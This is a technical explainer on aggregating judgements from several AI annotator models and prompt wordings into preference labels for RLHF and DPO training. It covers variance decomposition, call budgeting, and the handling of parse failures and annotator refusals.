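# Combining AI judgements from several prompts and annotator models into robust preference labels

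## How AI feedback becomes a preference label

A preference label records which of two responses to the same request is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect thousands or millions of these labels and train their models on them to produce better responses. Human labellers once did most of the judging, but since about 2022 other language models have done a growing share of it, a practice called AI feedback.

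An annotator is a language model that judges responses. Its judgement depends on which model it is and how the question is worded, so some developers put each question to several annotators in several wordings and combine the answers with an aggregation rule. This is a function, such as the mean or median, that turns several judgements of one item into a single number or label. The choice of rule matters because judgements can be wrong in different ways, and a rule can remove one kind of error but not another.

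### Training on preferences

Take a request $x$ and two responses to it, $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser). Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$ and that only the difference in reward matters:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 1 in reward means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

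Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that returns a number for any request and response, so that its numbers make the recorded choices as likely as possible. They then train the language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's distribution of responses is from that of a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into producing text that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

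Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. For any reward function, the penalised problem has a known solution: the best policy $\pi$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the request alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model $\pi_\theta$ itself:

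$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response $y$, the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the model in training than under the reference model.

A larger β lets the model fit the labels while staying closer to the reference. For the winner to have a fitted probability of 0.9, the gap between the two log-ratios must reach $\ln 9/\beta$, which is about 22 when β is 0.1 and about 7 when β is 0.3. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) instead describes a larger β as enforcing the label more strongly and a smaller one as anchoring the model more tightly to the reference. That description fits the early steps of training, when the gradient from each pair is proportional to β, whereas the original reading fits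 the point at which training would settle.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and better stability among DPO's advantages. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, regard DPO as weaker than training with a reward model. With either method, all the information about preferences comes from the labels. DPO's gradient gives most weight to pairs on which the model's implied rewards contradict the label. The model has most to learn from these pairs if the labels are right, but a wrong label gets most weight when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

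### Why AI annotators took over much of the work

Human labelling is slow and can cost more than AI labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. At that pace, people alone would have needed about two centuries to label the 26 million pairs in the final training set. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a label from GPT-4 cost $0.06 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 from a commercial labelling service.

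Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also argued in *Constitutional AI* that AI feedback is more transparent, because anyone can read a short list of written principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and grasp their combined effect. A developer who changes the principles can relabel the data without hiring anyone.

Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels train worse models than human labels by training models on each and asking people to compare the results. On summarisation, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to its starting point 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred each equally often. In a test of harmless dialogue, 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76%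 from the model trained on human labels.

Direct comparisons of the labels are less favourable to AI, and the results depend on the standard used. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gave 400 pairs to GPT-4 and three students, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. Yan and colleagues instead measured agreement with domain experts, which was about 70% for human labellers and 64% for AI annotators. Liu and colleagues used labels that people had verified under a strict protocol. AI annotators on their own matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. In these studies, AI annotators could replace an ordinary labeller but not a careful one, and their advantages were volume and price.

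### One pair, from request to label

Lee and colleagues published enough of their prompts to follow one pair of summaries through the labelling process. Both summarise a Reddit post whose author is in a long-distance relationship and worries that their girlfriend, who has yet to start college, will meet someone else. Summary 1 mentions insecurity over a "lack of college graduation", while Summary 2 states plainly that she has not begun college and that the author fears losing her.

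The judging prompt opens with a preamble, which is worded differently in each prompt variant. The "Base" variant tells the annotator in two sentences that it is an expert rater and asks which of the two summaries is better. The "Detailed" variant first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. After the preamble come the post, the two summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=". In some versions, the annotator writes out its reasons first, and the pipeline adds them to the prompt before asking for the verdict. For this pair, the annotator favoured Summary 2, partly on the false claim that Summary 1 describes the girlfriend as having already graduated.

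The raw output is the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose they are −0.97 and −0.52. Applying the softmax (exponentiating both and dividing each result by their sum) gives Summary 2 a probability of 0.61. The pipeline then repeats the call with the summaries in the opposite order. If the same summary now gets 0.79, the label is the average, 0.70.

The second call is there because the order of the responses affects which one annotators prefer. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, their largest annotator, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. Their smallest annotator did so in 56% of pairs and nearly always chose the second position.

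### The forms a judgement can take

A probability is only one way to write down such a judgement. The same pair could yield any of these:

- A winner: Summary 2.
- A probability: 0.70 for Summary 2. Training can use this directly as a soft label, a preference recorded as a probability instead of a choice of winner.
- A score for each response, say 5 and 7 out of 10. Lee and colleagues refine the coarse scale by weighting each score by its probability, so an annotator that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4.
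- A vector of attribute scores. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- A strength of preference. He and colleagues ask for the size of the gap between the responses and for the annotator's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1, and multiply them: a gap of 0.6 held with confidence 0.5 counts as 0.3.

Most conversions between these forms can't be reversed. Scores of 5 and 7 produce the same winner as scores of 2 and 9, so the scores can't be recovered from the winner. Averaging a vector also loses information. Attribute scores of (5, 1, 5, 5) and (4, 4, 4, 4) both average to 4, although the first response scores only 1 on truthfulness.

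### From one annotator to a grid

Early pipelines relied on a single annotator model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, was the first large demonstration. Its annotator was given a conversation, two responses and a written principle, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was less harmful. The normalised probabilities of the two options became the labels for 182,831 comparisons, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They reported, as a qualitative impression, that this made the preference model notably more robust than using a single principle. Each label still reflected the quirks of the one principle drawn for it.

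UltraFeedback followed in 2023 and applied AI feedback to a larger and more varied set of requests. A pool of 17 models produced its 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 scored them all. Other groups, including He and colleagues, have since trained on the data, so one annotator model's preferences have spread widely. The RLAIF study by Lee and colleagues, first circulated the same year, compared AI feedback directly with human feedback, which had been missing, and again used one annotator per label.

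The idea of a panel, a set of annotators whose judgements a developer combines, came from work on evaluating models rather than training them. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL, which uses three smaller models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). It combines right-or-wrong judgements by vote and scores from 1 to 5 by averaging. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. On one question-answering dataset, its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4.

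That gap slightly overstates the panel's advantage. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on the same set and beat the panel on another. GPT-4's kappa ranged from 0.518 to 0.725 as Verga and colleagues reworded its prompt, so wording accounted for much of its apparent weakness. The panel was useful mainly because nobody had to know in advance which annotator or prompt would perform well.

Recent training pipelines combine judgements from several models, using repeated answers or differently worded prompts for each. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used a changing group of language models that at first included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They combined each model's repeated answers, then merged the results across models. He and colleagues asked three annotators (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) the same question in three wordings: one cautious about safety, one focused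 on usefulness, and one that framed the judgement as a comparison.

In their notation, which suits the general case, $y_{ijk}$ is the judgement of item $i$ by annotator $j$ under prompt variant $k$. If a call is one judgement by one annotator under one variant, $J$ annotators and $K$ variants require $JK$ calls per pair. Three annotators and three variants would therefore require nine calls per pair, or 539,640 for the 59,960 pairs that He and colleagues labelled. Showing every pair in both orders would double that total.

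| Pipeline | Annotators per pair ($J$) | Prompt variants per pair ($K$) | Form of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 1 | 1, drawn from 16 | Probability |
| Cui and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Four scores, 1 to 5 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 | 1, in both orders | Probability |
| Verga and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Right or wrong; scores 1 to 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Several | 1, with repeated answers | Winner |
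| He and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Gap size and confidence |

More calls to AI annotators do not guarantee better training data. Liu and colleagues filtered preference pairs using only AI annotators, combining answers within and across models. The resulting reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which they thought might be due to chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. They suspected that their AI annotators were not good enough, which no rule for combining answers can fix.

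### Four ways for a judgement to be wrong

Most of what can go wrong in the grid fits into one line:

$$y_{ijk} = q_i + a_j + b_k + s_i + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $q_i$ is the judgement an ideal expert would give, $a_j$ and $b_k$ are the constant biases of the annotator and the wording, $s_i$ is an error shared by all the annotators, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. The formula does not cover gross errors, because a badly wrong judgement may bear no relation to $q_i$. In the examples below, the response deserves 6 out of 10.

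Random noise moves scores up or down with no consistent direction. For example, five calls might return 6, 7, 5, 7 and 5, which average 6. Averaging more calls shrinks this error, provided that the extra calls are as good as the first. But Lee and colleagues found that averaging over 16 randomly sampled chains of reasoning cut agreement with people from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%, and they suspected that random sampling had made the reasoning itself worse.

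An offset is a constant amount by which an annotator or prompt variant scores higher or lower than others. If an annotator adds 1.5 to every score, a response that deserves 6 gets 7.5 and one that deserves 4 gets 5.5. The difference is still 2, so the better response still wins. An offset can cause errors when the two scores come from different annotators, or when a developer keeps only responses above a fixed score. In comparisons, a constant preference for the response shown first works like an offset, and judging the pair in both orders cancels it.

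A shared bias pushes many annotators the same way on the same items. Suppose a concise response deserves 6 and a padded one 5.5, but every annotator gives the padded one an extra point for length. The padded response wins by 6.5 to 6, whether there are three annotators or three hundred. In the formula, $s_i$ and $q_i$ carry the same index, so the grid alone cannot separate them. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists position, style and self-enhancement (a model's preference for its own output) among the known biases of AI judges. Of these, self-enhancement is the easiest for a panel to reduce. Verga and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, where human votes had placed it fourth. A panel of models from several companies dilutes such favouritism because each member favours a different model, but it does not dilute a preference for length that all its members share.

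A gross error is a judgement that is simply wrong, often by a wide margin. Suppose four calls return 6, 6, 7 and 6, and a fifth returns 1 because the annotator mixed up the two responses. The mean falls to 5.2, while the median stays at 6. Lee and colleagues report a real case in which an annotator credited one summary with a detail about a parasite that appeared only in the other, and so picked the wrong summary. Statisticians call a small share of such values among ordinary noisy ones contamination, but in a panel of three, a single gross error is a third of the data.

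## Measuring how much annotator choice and prompt wording matter

A developer who can make nine calls for each pair could use nine annotators, nine wordings, nine repeats of one question, or a mixture. The best mixture depends on how much of the disagreement between calls comes from each source. The developer can measure this in a pilot on a few hundred pairs before labelling the full dataset.

### A pilot that crosses annotators with wordings

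In the pilot, every annotator judges every pair under every prompt variant, a design that statisticians call fully crossed. If each annotator had its own wording, nobody could tell whether a disagreement came from the annotator or the wording.

A pilot with one annotator and one wording can't measure how much either matters. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers against ten-point checklists. Although 4.7% of the model's marks were wrong, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for its marks and 0.523 for error-free marks of the same answers. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of answers. Zhu also finds that three wordings are too few to estimate the effect of wording precisely, so five or six would be safer.

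Each cell of the grid needs at least two identical calls. An annotator can answer the same prompt differently the second time, and with one call per cell this noise looks like an effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, worked out how large the mistake is. With $K$ wordings, both response orders and $r$ identical calls per cell, the naive estimate of wording variance is too high by

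$$\frac{K-1}{2Kr}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where $U_{\text{call}}$ is the probability that two identical calls disagree. Their correction counts agreement only between distinct calls. With six wordings and four repeats, the excess is about a tenth of $U_{\text{call}}$, and that was enough to reverse a comparison. Before the correction, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019). After it, Qwen3.6 looked less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018).

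Four annotators, five wordings, two orders and two repeats require 80 calls per pair, or 16,000 calls for 200 pairs. That is about 3% of the calls required to run a nine-call grid on the 59,960 pairs that He and colleagues labelled.

Suppose first that annotators score responses one at a time. The pilot makes it possible to split up the noise term of the simple formula in the previous section:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + m_i + a_j + b_k + (ma)_{ij} + (mb)_{ik} + (ab)_{jk} + e_{ijk}$$

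Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $m_i$ is how far response $i$ lies above or below it. The offsets of annotator $j$ and wording $k$ are $a_j$ and $b_k$. The terms in brackets are interactions, which depend on a combination:

- $(ma)_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s particular liking for response $i$.
- $(mb)_{ik}$ is the effect of wording $k$ on response $i$.
- $(ab)_{jk}$ is the extra generosity or strictness of annotator $j$ under wording $k$, whatever the response.

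Whatever is left over goes into $e_{ijk}$.

A least-squares fit chooses the offsets that minimise the sum of squared residuals. In a complete grid, the offset for each annotator or wording is its average score minus the overall average. Subtracting both offsets from each score makes the scores comparable across annotators and wordings. If some calls failed, plain averages can be misleading, because an annotator that failed on the worst responses would have an inflated average. The developer should then fit the offsets by regression on the calls that succeeded.

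### Which differences can change a preference

Three annotators score two responses to the same request, out of 10:

| Annotator | Response 1 | Response 2 | Offset | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | −1.5 | 6.5 and 5.5 |
| Y | 8 | 7 | +1.5 | 6.5 and 5.5 |
| Z | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 and 7 |

X's and Y's scores differ by three points on each response, but both put Response 1 ahead by one point, so this large difference is harmless. Z has no offset but scores Response 2 higher, which could change the label.

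The same thing happens in the formula. Subtract one response's score from the other's, with the same annotator and wording for both, and $\mu$, $a_j$, $b_k$ and $(ab)_{jk}$ all cancel. What remains is

$$d_{ijk} = \delta_i + \alpha_{ij} + \pi_{ik} + \rho_{ijk}$$

where $i$ now stands for a pair. The margin $\delta_i$ is what the average annotator would give under the average wording. Annotator $j$ departs from it by $\alpha_{ij}$ on this pair and wording $k$ by $\pi_{ik}$, and $\rho_{ijk}$ is the rest, including call noise. Call the variances of these last three terms $A$, $P$ and $R$. They are the variance components that matter for preference labels, because only they can change the winner. A large annotator share in the variance of raw scores may consist entirely of offsets, and a small share may hide interactions that reverse preferences.

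Offset correction is still worth doing when a pipeline combines annotators' raw scores before comparing responses. In the table, the median raw score is 5 for Response 1 and 7 for Response 2, although two of the three annotators prefer Response 1. After correction, the medians are 6.5 and 5.5, which matches the majority preference.

The cancellation doesn't help when a generous annotator gives both responses 10, because the scores no longer show any difference between them. It also doesn't correct for an annotator that spreads its scores widely, which scales the margin instead of shifting it. An annotator that compares the two responses in a single call has to judge them in both orders, which doubles all the call counts below.

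To estimate $A$, the developer averages $d$ over wordings for each pair and annotator, then subtracts what the pair's average and the annotator's average would predict. For $I$ pairs, $J$ annotators and $K$ wordings, the mean square of what is left is

$$MS_{A} = \frac{K}{(I-1)(J-1)}\sum_{i,j}\big(\bar d_{ij\cdot} - \bar d_{i\cdot\cdot} - \bar d_{\cdot j\cdot} + \bar d_{\cdot\cdot\cdot}\big)^2$$

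The expected value of $MS_A$ is $KA + R$. $MS_R$, the mean square left after removing every one-way and two-way average, estimates $R$. So $\hat A = (MS_A - MS_R)/K$ and, with wordings in place of annotators, $\hat P = (MS_P - MS_R)/J$. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) estimate the components of benchmark scores this way in *CyclicJudge*, and set any negative estimate to zero. The spread among identical calls in a cell shows how much of $R$ is call noise. If each $d$ is an average over repeats, $MS_R$ contains only a fraction of that noise, so the developer has to add the rest back before planning single calls.

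### Dividing a budget of calls

Now average $d$ over a grid of $J$ annotators and $K$ wordings. An annotator's departure $\alpha_{ij}$ is the same in all $K$ of its calls, so only additional annotators average it out, and it contributes $A/J$. A wording's departure is the same for every annotator and contributes $P/K$. The residual is fresh in each of the $JK$ calls. If the annotators and wordings are random draws with independent effects, the variance of the average around $\delta_i$ is

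$$\frac{A}{J} + \frac{P}{K} + \frac{R}{JK}$$

With the illustrative values $A = 0.06$, $P = 0.01$ and $R = 0.05$, a single call has variance 0.12. The last column below gives the chance that the average picks the wrong winner when the margin $\delta_i$ is 0.2 and the errors are normally distributed.

| Nine calls | Variance | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, one wording, nine repeats | 0.076 to 0.120 | 23% to 28% |
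| One annotator, nine wordings | 0.067 | 22% |
| Three annotators × three wordings | 0.029 | 12% |
| Nine annotators sharing one wording | 0.022 | 9% |
| Nine annotators, each with its own wording | 0.013 | 4% |

Repeats do worst because they reduce only the call noise. The range in the first row depends on how much of $R$ is call noise. A call to a new annotator with a new wording draws all three components afresh, so it is at least as good as a repeat at equal price and quality.

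For a full grid with $N$ calls, substituting $K = N/J$ gives $A/J + PJ/N + R/N$, which is lowest at $J = \sqrt{NA/P}$. The ratio of annotators to wordings, $J/K$, should therefore equal $A/P$, which is six to one here.

But once the pilot is over, a full grid is unnecessary. The last row of the table has no shared wording, so its variance is $(A+P+R)/9$. A developer with only three good annotators can give each one three wordings that the others don't use, nine in all, for a variance of 0.027 instead of 0.029. The gain is small because $P$ is small, but it requires only writing six more prompts.

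This assumes that the ninth annotator is as good as the first. A poor annotator has larger individual errors and can make the average worse. The formula also leaves out errors that the whole panel shares, and dividing the calls differently does not reduce them.

### Offsets in published scores

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, crossed four open-weight annotators with nine prompting strategies in 27 languages and collected over a million scores from 1 to 5. The strategies included asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding scored examples and translating the instructions, so they differ more than ordinary rewordings do. These are the shares of the total variance in scores, a measure called $\eta^2$:

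| Task | Annotator | Strategy | Annotator × strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| Translation | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Summarisation | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Mathematics | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |

Across all tasks, the annotator matters about seven times as much as the strategy, and in mathematics the interaction matters more than either. These shares don't belong in the formula for preference labels. All three columns, including the last ($(ab)_{jk}$), describe shifts in average scores, which cancel when the same annotator and prompt score both responses. In addition, most of the outputs were human-written references, which often scored near the top of the scale and left little room for differences.

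Their comparison with human ratings of translations is more informative, because adding a constant to every score cannot change a rank correlation. Writing the instructions in the language of the translation instead of English raised Gemma 3's correlation from 0.406 to 0.455 and lowered Aya Expanse's from 0.326 to 0.219. The change must have reordered the translations, although some of the reordering may be between languages rather than within them. Because a prompt that improves one model's judgements may worsen another's, a developer should test wordings separately on each annotator.

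In a study by Zhu and colleagues, five models judged their own and one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. With one annotator and one answer per question, the annotator's offset accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's average score, because averaging over 80 questions shrinks the other components but not the offset.

Their remedy, CyclicJudge, hands successive answers to successive annotators in rotation. Each annotator then has an equal share of the answers, and the offsets cancel in the average at a price of one call per answer. They compared four ways to spend five calls per question by how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

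- A single annotator, picked at random, gave a different winner 51% of the time.
- A random annotator for each answer did so 33% of the time.
- All five annotators on one answer did so 27% of the time.
- Rotation did so 20% of the time.

Extra calls to the single annotator did not help. Its rate was still about 50% with 50 calls per question.

For preference data, the rotation has to change annotators only between pairs, so that the same annotator scores both responses in a pair and its offset cancels. The variance of annotator offsets for Gemini 3 Flash's answers was 0.435. With that variance, using two different annotators from a panel of five to score a pair would add an error to the margin with a standard deviation of about one point on the ten-point scale.

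The same experiment also shows interactions between the annotator and the model being scored, which do not cancel when two models are compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored GPT-5.2's answers 0.23 points below the panel average and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers 1.14 points below, which would add 0.91 points to GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen. Qwen gave its own answers and Gemini's the same average, 8.02, although the panel put Gemini 1.62 points ahead. Subtracting a constant from all of Qwen's scores would not restore that gap, but adding calls to annotators from other model families would dilute Qwen's favouritism.

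### What repeats can and cannot buy

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared how much scores varied when one model repeated a judgement and when different models made it, using *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. When GPT-4o mini scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality it was judging. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each scored the same output, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. Dalerci and colleagues describe this as two to four times the variance, but the figures are standard deviations, so the variance is about 5 to 17 times as large.

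Part of that gap arises because some annotators give higher scores overall. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral's average was 0.075 above GPT-4o mini's. The annotators also disagreed about which outputs were better, with an average rank correlation between them of only 0.43 to 0.68. In this case, adding a second annotator would help far more than calling the first one again.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated the comparisons more times, with two OpenAI models each judging 29 response pairs 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same annotator's majority verdict on that pair. That figure includes position effects, because the order of the responses changed at random between calls. With one prompt wording, a majority vote over about 11 calls matched the annotator's 50-call verdict 95% of the time. But the two annotators' majority verdicts agreed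 on only 76% of the pairs, so repeating calls to one annotator does not remove the effect of annotator choice.

Yagubyan's results also give the least support to the claim that annotator choice matters much more than prompt wording. Switching to a second, equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, about as often as switching annotators did. The test covered only ten questions, and the response pairs were deliberately close in quality.

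### How often wording changes a verdict

A larger comparison favours spending on models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions matched the reference answers. They varied the model, prompt detail and reasoning effort across 60 configurations. The table shows how often the verdict changed when they varied one choice and held the others fixed. The ambiguous items are the 47 on which fewer than 90% of configurations agreed.

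| Choice varied | All items | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt detail | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |

The rates in the second column are high partly because of how the items were selected, and the rates include random variation between calls. Reasoning effort had no statistically significant effect. If it made no real difference, then about 13.5% of verdicts on ambiguous items change by chance, and changing the prompt detail adds only 4 percentage points, while changing the model adds 23.

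Here too, some of the model effect is a consistent difference in leniency. On the items where at least 90% but not all of the configurations agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right ones. A lenient and a strict annotator can disagree about whether an answer passes and still agree about which of two answers is better.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also collected ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Averaging three models cut the deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity, most of the 42% reduction expected from three equally accurate models with independent errors. They recommend using two or three models. Toxicity ratings also depended heavily on the scale. A scale from −3 to 3 raised them, particularly with short prompts. If the pilot reveals such a fault, the developer should drop the faulty variant,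 since averaging would reduce the error without removing it.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, isolated the effect of wording with 880 items and 25 annotators. Each annotator answered each item under two equivalent wordings and also answered identical prompts twice. The cost of rewording is the agreement between identical calls minus the agreement between wordings:

- 18.1 percentage points for ratings of coherence from 1 to 5
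- 5.7 points for factual accuracy
- 4.5 points for preference between two responses
- 3.4 points for relevance

Ratings can vary more on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. This is a reason to ask for comparisons when the goal is a preference label, or at least to collect coherence ratings with several prompt wordings.

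The preference figure also gives a rough estimate of the variance that wording causes within one annotator. If a verdict counts as 0 or 1, the expected loss of agreement is twice this variance, so a loss of 0.045 implies a variance of about 0.022. This covers $P$ and the part of $R$ that is specific to one annotator's reading of one wording.

Annotators differ widely around the average. On preferences, Gemma 4 31B lost 0.4 points and Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1, so nine wordings would be wasted on Gemma but might be worth using with Llama. Bellibatlu and colleagues are also cautious about the average because models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. After they allowed for this, only the coherence and factuality effects were clearly above the 2 points they regard as practically meaningful. A pilot with three models from one company would have the same problem and would probably underestimate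 $A$.

### Temperature and the order of the responses

Feng and colleagues studied one annotator at a time, so their results do not help in deciding how many annotators to use. They do change the advice on wordings and repeats in two ways.

The first is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. When it was lowered from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls to Qwen3.6 disagreed fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the variance due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Suppose one wording slightly favours the first candidate and another slightly favours the second. At temperature 1, both wordings produce a mixture of verdicts. At temperature 0, each always produces its more likely verdict, so the two wordings consistently disagree. Repeating a call then adds almost no information, and adding another wording becomes more useful. The uncorrected estimate of wording variance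 was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it would not have shown the increase. The pilot should run at the temperature that the developer will use for the full dataset.

The second is how to combine wordings with response orders. With four calls to one annotator, a developer could use two wordings in both orders, or four wordings with two in each order. Both plans cancel a constant preference for one position. But the strength of that preference may vary with the wording, and only the first plan cancels this variation, because it shows each wording in both orders. Write $P'$ for the variance due to wording within this annotator and $G$ for the variance due to the interaction of wording and order. Ignoring call noise, which is the same for both plans, the first has variance $P'/2$ and the second $(P'+G)/4$, so four wordings are better exactly when $P'$ is larger than $G$. For a fixed pool of wordings,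 Feng and colleagues add a correction that does not affect which plan is better. In ten settings, the plan they chose from pilot data came within 1.77 percentage points of either fixed plan in accuracy, so choosing between the plans is a refinement that doesn't justify redesigning a pipeline.

They also show that lower variance can come with lower accuracy. For example, one annotator might pick the better response 60% of the time in either order, while another picks it 100% of the time in one order and 20% in the other. Both average 60%. With two calls in each order, the variance measure is 0.12 for the first annotator and 0.04 for the second. But the second annotator's votes tie more often, so it reaches a correct majority on 36% of pairs, compared with 48% for the first. If a coin toss settles the ties, the second annotator is more accurate instead, at 68% compared with 65%. Variance components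 alone are not enough to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall, so some of the pilot's pairs should have trusted human labels.

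## Cleaning the judgements before combining them

Some of the disagreement that a pilot finds between annotators and between prompt wordings comes from faults in the pipeline. For example, a failed call may be recorded as a score of zero, or a verdict may depend on which response was shown first. Simple checks remove many of these errors. A developer should run them before choosing an aggregation rule, because the best rule depends on the errors that remain.

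### Failed calls

A parser is the code that extracts a score from an annotator's text. Some parsers return 0 when they find no valid score. Suppose three annotators rate a response on a scale from 0 to 4. Two give it a 4 and the third produces broken output. The mean is 2.67 if the parser records the failure as 0, and 4 if it records the score as missing. The median is 4 either way, but if two outputs are broken and recorded as 0, the median is 0 even though the only real score is 4.

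*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) released the outputs of annotators whose parser turned malformed answers, refusals and missing fields into zeros. The table shows how often 13 open-weight models failed on UltraFeedback and on two datasets with human judgements of responses, HelpSteer 2 and 3.

| Dataset | Average failure rate | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 0% |
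| HelpSteer 2 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| HelpSteer 3 | 3.4% | 33% |

The 33% figure is for Gemma-4B, the smallest model, which accounts for three quarters of the failures on HelpSteer 3. Larger models also fail. Adding three Claude models raises the average failure rate on HelpSteer 3 to 6.0%, which implies that those three failed about 17% of the time.

Many unreadable judgements can be recovered. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), fewer than 3% of outputs had no readable score, and in over half of those the annotator had written the score in words or run out of space before reaching it. A better parser and a higher length limit would recover most of these. An overly strict parser also rejects outputs that contain a verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) could use only 1,831 of 2,400 MT-Bench comparisons from Llama 3.1 8B because the model often broke the required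 three-line format, although 99.4% of its outputs reached a verdict.

Retrying helps less when the input causes the failure. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), about 3.3% of calls still had no verdict after two retries. One cause was very long outputs, which came close to some annotators' context limits. Dropping such calls removes long responses more often than short ones. A parser should also check that the fields aren't empty, because in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), some annotators returned valid JSON (a standard data format) with nothing in it.

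### Refusals

Refusals need their own code, separate from parsing failures, because they are not missing at random. Whether an annotator answers depends on the subject of the request. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one annotator declined a quarter of the items on relevance while another, given identical prompts, declined none. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, Claude refused to score two of six safety questions regardless of the response. The published safety average therefore covered only four questions, and this was not noted in the original report.

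If a developer drops refusals, only the annotators willing to judge sensitive requests will label them. Those annotators may also be more tolerant of harmful responses, which would make the safety labels more lenient. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a prompt's wording can change whether an annotator answers, so rewording the prompt until every annotator answers is not a neutral fix. If a developer compares two wordings using only the answered items, the two sets of items may differ.

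They report worst-case bounds alongside their estimates, and the same idea works for a single label. Suppose two annotators prefer Response 1, one prefers Response 2 and two refuse. Response 1 has 67% of the votes cast, but its support in the full panel could be from 40% to 80%, depending on how the two who refused would have voted, so the pair needs more annotators or a human. If three prefer Response 1, one prefers Response 2 and one refuses, the range is 60% to 80%, so Response 1 keeps its majority either way.

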